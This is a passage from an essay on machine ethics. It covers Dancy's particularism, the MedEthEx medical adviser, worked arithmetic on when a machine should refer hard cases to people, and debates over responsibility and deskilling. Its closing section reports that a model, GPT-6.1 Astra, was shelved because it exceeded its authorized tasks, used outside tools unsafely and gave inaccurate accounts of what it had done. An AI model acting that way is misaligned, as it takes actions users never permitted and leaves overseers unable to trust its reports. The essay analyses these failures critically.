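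Even Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, accepts much of this. In an online discussion of Allen's *The Future of Moral Machines*, he wrote that a machine only has to pick the appropriate option in each situation, though he thought that was already asking a great deal. It need not follow moral principles, or even have the concept of an appropriate action. He suggested that neural networks might learn from cases to choose appropriately, as children do. Engineers might then copy the skill from one machine to another, whereas every person has to learn it afresh. But he thought it was hopeless to build machines that follow moral principles, because people don't judge that way.

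Danielson's main complaint is that Wallach and Allen overemphasize autonomy. They cite the American blackout of 2003, in which control systems at power plants began shutting down with almost no time for anyone to intervene. Many other machines leave people plenty of time to intervene. A program that collects personal data from the web has no split-second deadline, so its owners have no excuse for leaving it unsupervised. Other designs remove the moral choice. A lift is a kind of driverless train, but trolley problems don't arise because its shaft keeps people off the track. Danielson's examples show that engineers often have a simpler option than functional morality, though not that functional morality is useless.

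### An adviser with three duties

The Andersons, who later made GenEth, built one of the first programs with something like functional morality. MedEthEx, a medical adviser they described in *AI Magazine* in 2007, deals with a single dilemma. When a patient refuses a treatment that a health worker recommended, the worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

The program uses three duties from a standard textbook of medical ethics: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. Someone scores each of the two actions on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. In one case, an irrational fear of medicines leads a patient to refuse an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. Accepting his refusal scores −2 for both avoiding harm and doing good, and only +1 for autonomy, because fear has distorted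 his choice.

The Andersons gave the program four cases in which ethicists agreed on the right action. The program compared the two actions' scores on each duty and searched for a principle that would give the right answer in all four cases. The principle it found is that the worker should challenge a refusal if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to avoid harm, even slightly, or seriously violate the duty to do good. The Andersons count eighteen possible combinations of scores in the dilemma, and ethicists accepted the program's answers to the other fourteen. According to Formosa and Ryan, the Andersons say that nobody had stated this principle before.

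A card with eighteen lines would give the same advice, so the program's accuracy is not very impressive. The principle is more valuable because a doctor can read it and object to it. The hardest work comes before the program runs, when someone has to judge whether fear, pain or a pushy relative has made a refusal less than fully autonomous. That judgment takes the kind of sensitivity McDowell describes. But Dawes found that people are good at identifying the features that matter and bad at combining them, so the Andersons may have divided the work sensibly.

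MedEthEx, which advises doctors, and the "ethical governor" that Ronald Arkin designed for military robots each cover only one field. Formosa and Ryan think that such narrow systems are already within reach, and that in medicine and war they can draw on broad, though not universal, agreement about the principles. Graff's objections also have less force in areas where institutions have already debated and published their rules. His medicine robot needed information about whether a patient's relatives were overbearing, but a program that checks whether a clinic asked for consent before sharing a patient's records needs no information about the relatives.

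### Knowing when to refer a case

A machine that can handle only some cases is useful only if someone restricts it to those cases, or if it restricts itself. Suppose an advice service receives 10,000 cases a year, 1,000 of them hard, and we can tell afterwards which verdicts were wrong. The people who now do the work get 400 of the easy cases and 200 of the hard ones wrong. A machine would get only 180 of the easy cases wrong, but it would get 500 of the hard ones wrong.

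| Who judges | Easy cases wrong | Hard cases wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge everything | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| The machine refers every hard case to people | 180 | 200 | 380 |
| The machine judges everything | 180 | 500 | 680 |

The same machine removes more than a third of the mistakes if it recognises the hard cases and refers them to people, but adds 80 mistakes if it recognises none of them. It can do better than people alone by recognising only some. People get 20 per cent of the hard cases wrong and the machine gets 50 per cent wrong, so each hard case it refers prevents 0.3 mistakes on average. To more than offset the 80 extra mistakes, it must refer at least 267 of the 1,000 hard cases.

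The machine has to be much better at recognising hard cases if mistakes in them do more harm. Suppose a mistake in a hard case does as much harm as ten mistakes in easy cases. People then do 2,400 units of harm, and the machine does 5,180 if it judges everything. Each hard case it refers to people prevents three units, so it must refer at least 927 of them to do less harm than people. Needless referrals matter much less. If the machine also referred 1,000 typical easy cases, people would make only about 24 more mistakes in those cases than the machine would have, and they would judge only 2,000 cases in total instead of 10,000. A machine that is unsure should therefore usually refer the case.

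Engineers often propose that a robot in a difficult situation should stop and wait for a person. Wallach and Allen ask whether such a machine would be autonomous enough. Danielson replies that it may do its job well whether or not it fits anyone's definition of a moral agent. Waiting for a person doesn't work, though, when stopping is itself dangerous or the person would answer too late, as in a car that is about to crash.

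### Whether anyone needs moral machines

Most of the practical objections to moral machines have nothing to do with computability. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) make the broadest one in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, arguing that nobody has given a good reason to build them. If every device that might harm someone needed moral reasoning, kettles and fridges would need it too. We make a lawnmower safe with a guard over its blades. Even in matters of life and death, a machine can help without deciding anything. An AI called Corti listens to emergency calls and estimates from the caller's speech and breathing whether someone is having a heart attack, but the human operator decides what to do.

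Formosa and Ryan agree that safety is enough for kitchen appliances, but they think it is sometimes not enough for other machines. A robot nurse with too little medicine for all its patients has to choose who gets it, and making the robot safer doesn't determine who should come first. Safety can also conflict with other values. A robot designed only for safety might pressure a patient to take pills she has a right to refuse. Formosa and Ryan want machines to weigh such considerations themselves when asking a person would be impossible, too slow or inappropriate.

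Formosa and Ryan's reply is strongest for cars. Robbins has suggested elsewhere that engineers could confine driverless cars to special roads without pedestrians, much as a dishwasher encloses the washing of dishes. Formosa and Ryan answer that people everywhere else would still be left to human drivers, who may be more dangerous, and that an animal could still get onto the special roads. Their reply is weaker for the woman who refuses her pills, because the robot will usually have time to call a nurse.

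Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also doubt that we know what a moral machine should do. They describe a car that will not start if the driver has been drinking. A woman who has had a few drinks tries to escape a violent partner in the car, but it does not start. The example shows how hard such decisions are, but it also counts against the alternative they prefer. The car is an ordinary safety device, and she cannot escape in it because it cannot take account of her reason for driving.

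### Responsibility and lost skills

Robert Sparrow's objection to military robots, in a 2007 paper, was about who would be responsible for a wrongful killing. He argued that it would be unfair to blame programmers for conduct they could not predict, or commanders for decisions they did not control, and pointless to blame the robot because nobody can punish it. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, armies planned to give small groups of soldiers more robots than anyone could oversee, so the robots would have had to be moral agents themselves. Sparrow doubted that anyone could build such robots in time and called for a ban.

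*Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* denies that responsibility can disappear in this way. A mousetrap has no responsibility because people supplied all its rules. A learning machine changes its own rules, but people supplied the program that makes the changes, so on this argument the machine has no responsibility either and people keep all of it. How to divide it among them is a separate question, and a difficult one for learned systems. Delphi's verdicts came from its engineers' training program and the answers of many crowdworkers, and hardly anyone would blame a crowdworker for Delphi's approval of genocide.

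Formosa and Ryan think the law can settle the matter, much as it holds owners responsible for dogs they cannot fully control. One proposal would make everyone who uses a driverless car pay a tax or insurance premium to compensate the people such cars injure. They acknowledge that this would not satisfy those who want a particular person punished. Compensation may be enough for most road accidents, but it seems inadequate for unlawful killings in war, which we want commanders to have a reason to prevent. Sparrow has also argued that letting robots kill shows disrespect for the enemy's humanity, an objection that would apply even to a robot that never chose the wrong target.

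The philosopher Shannon Vallor has warned of moral deskilling, the loss of moral skills that people no longer practise. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins take up this worry and point out that for Aristotle, practising moral judgment is part of living well. Formosa and Ryan reply that people could still practise with friends and family and in their own lives, and that it would be perverse to keep making worse decisions just for practice.

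Staff at the advice service would no longer see the easy cases on which they learned the work, so they might become worse at the hard ones. With perfect referral, the service makes 180 mistakes plus any its staff make in the hard cases. It loses its advantage over people alone when the staff get more than 420 of the hard cases wrong, over twice as many as before. Deskilling on that scale might take years to appear, and the service could guard against it by giving staff some easy cases to judge.

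Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, but would let academic research continue. Formosa and Ryan want developers to proceed carefully and in suitable contexts, so the two pairs disagree mainly about commercial products.

### A model that exceeded its authority

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking with the user, and that in some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

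No theorem explains this failure, since the model's predecessor was also a program on a digital computer and behaved better in these respects. Checking whether a tool is on a list of permitted tools is a very simple computation, but working out what a user meant to permit is harder. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a flight, and the airline's website rejects her credit card. The agent could book the flight with her employer's card, which is also on file, but a good assistant would ask first.

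OpenAI had also made progress against what it calls "model laziness", in which a model stops before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to get a model to push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. Digital Trends reports that the new model was better at complex tasks but worse at keeping to users' limits. That made it less fit to use, despite its greater competence. The machine in the advice service refers a case because it might get the answer wrong. An agent with a user's credit cards also has to stop when it knows how to continue but lacks permission, and better judgment about flights will not make it do so.
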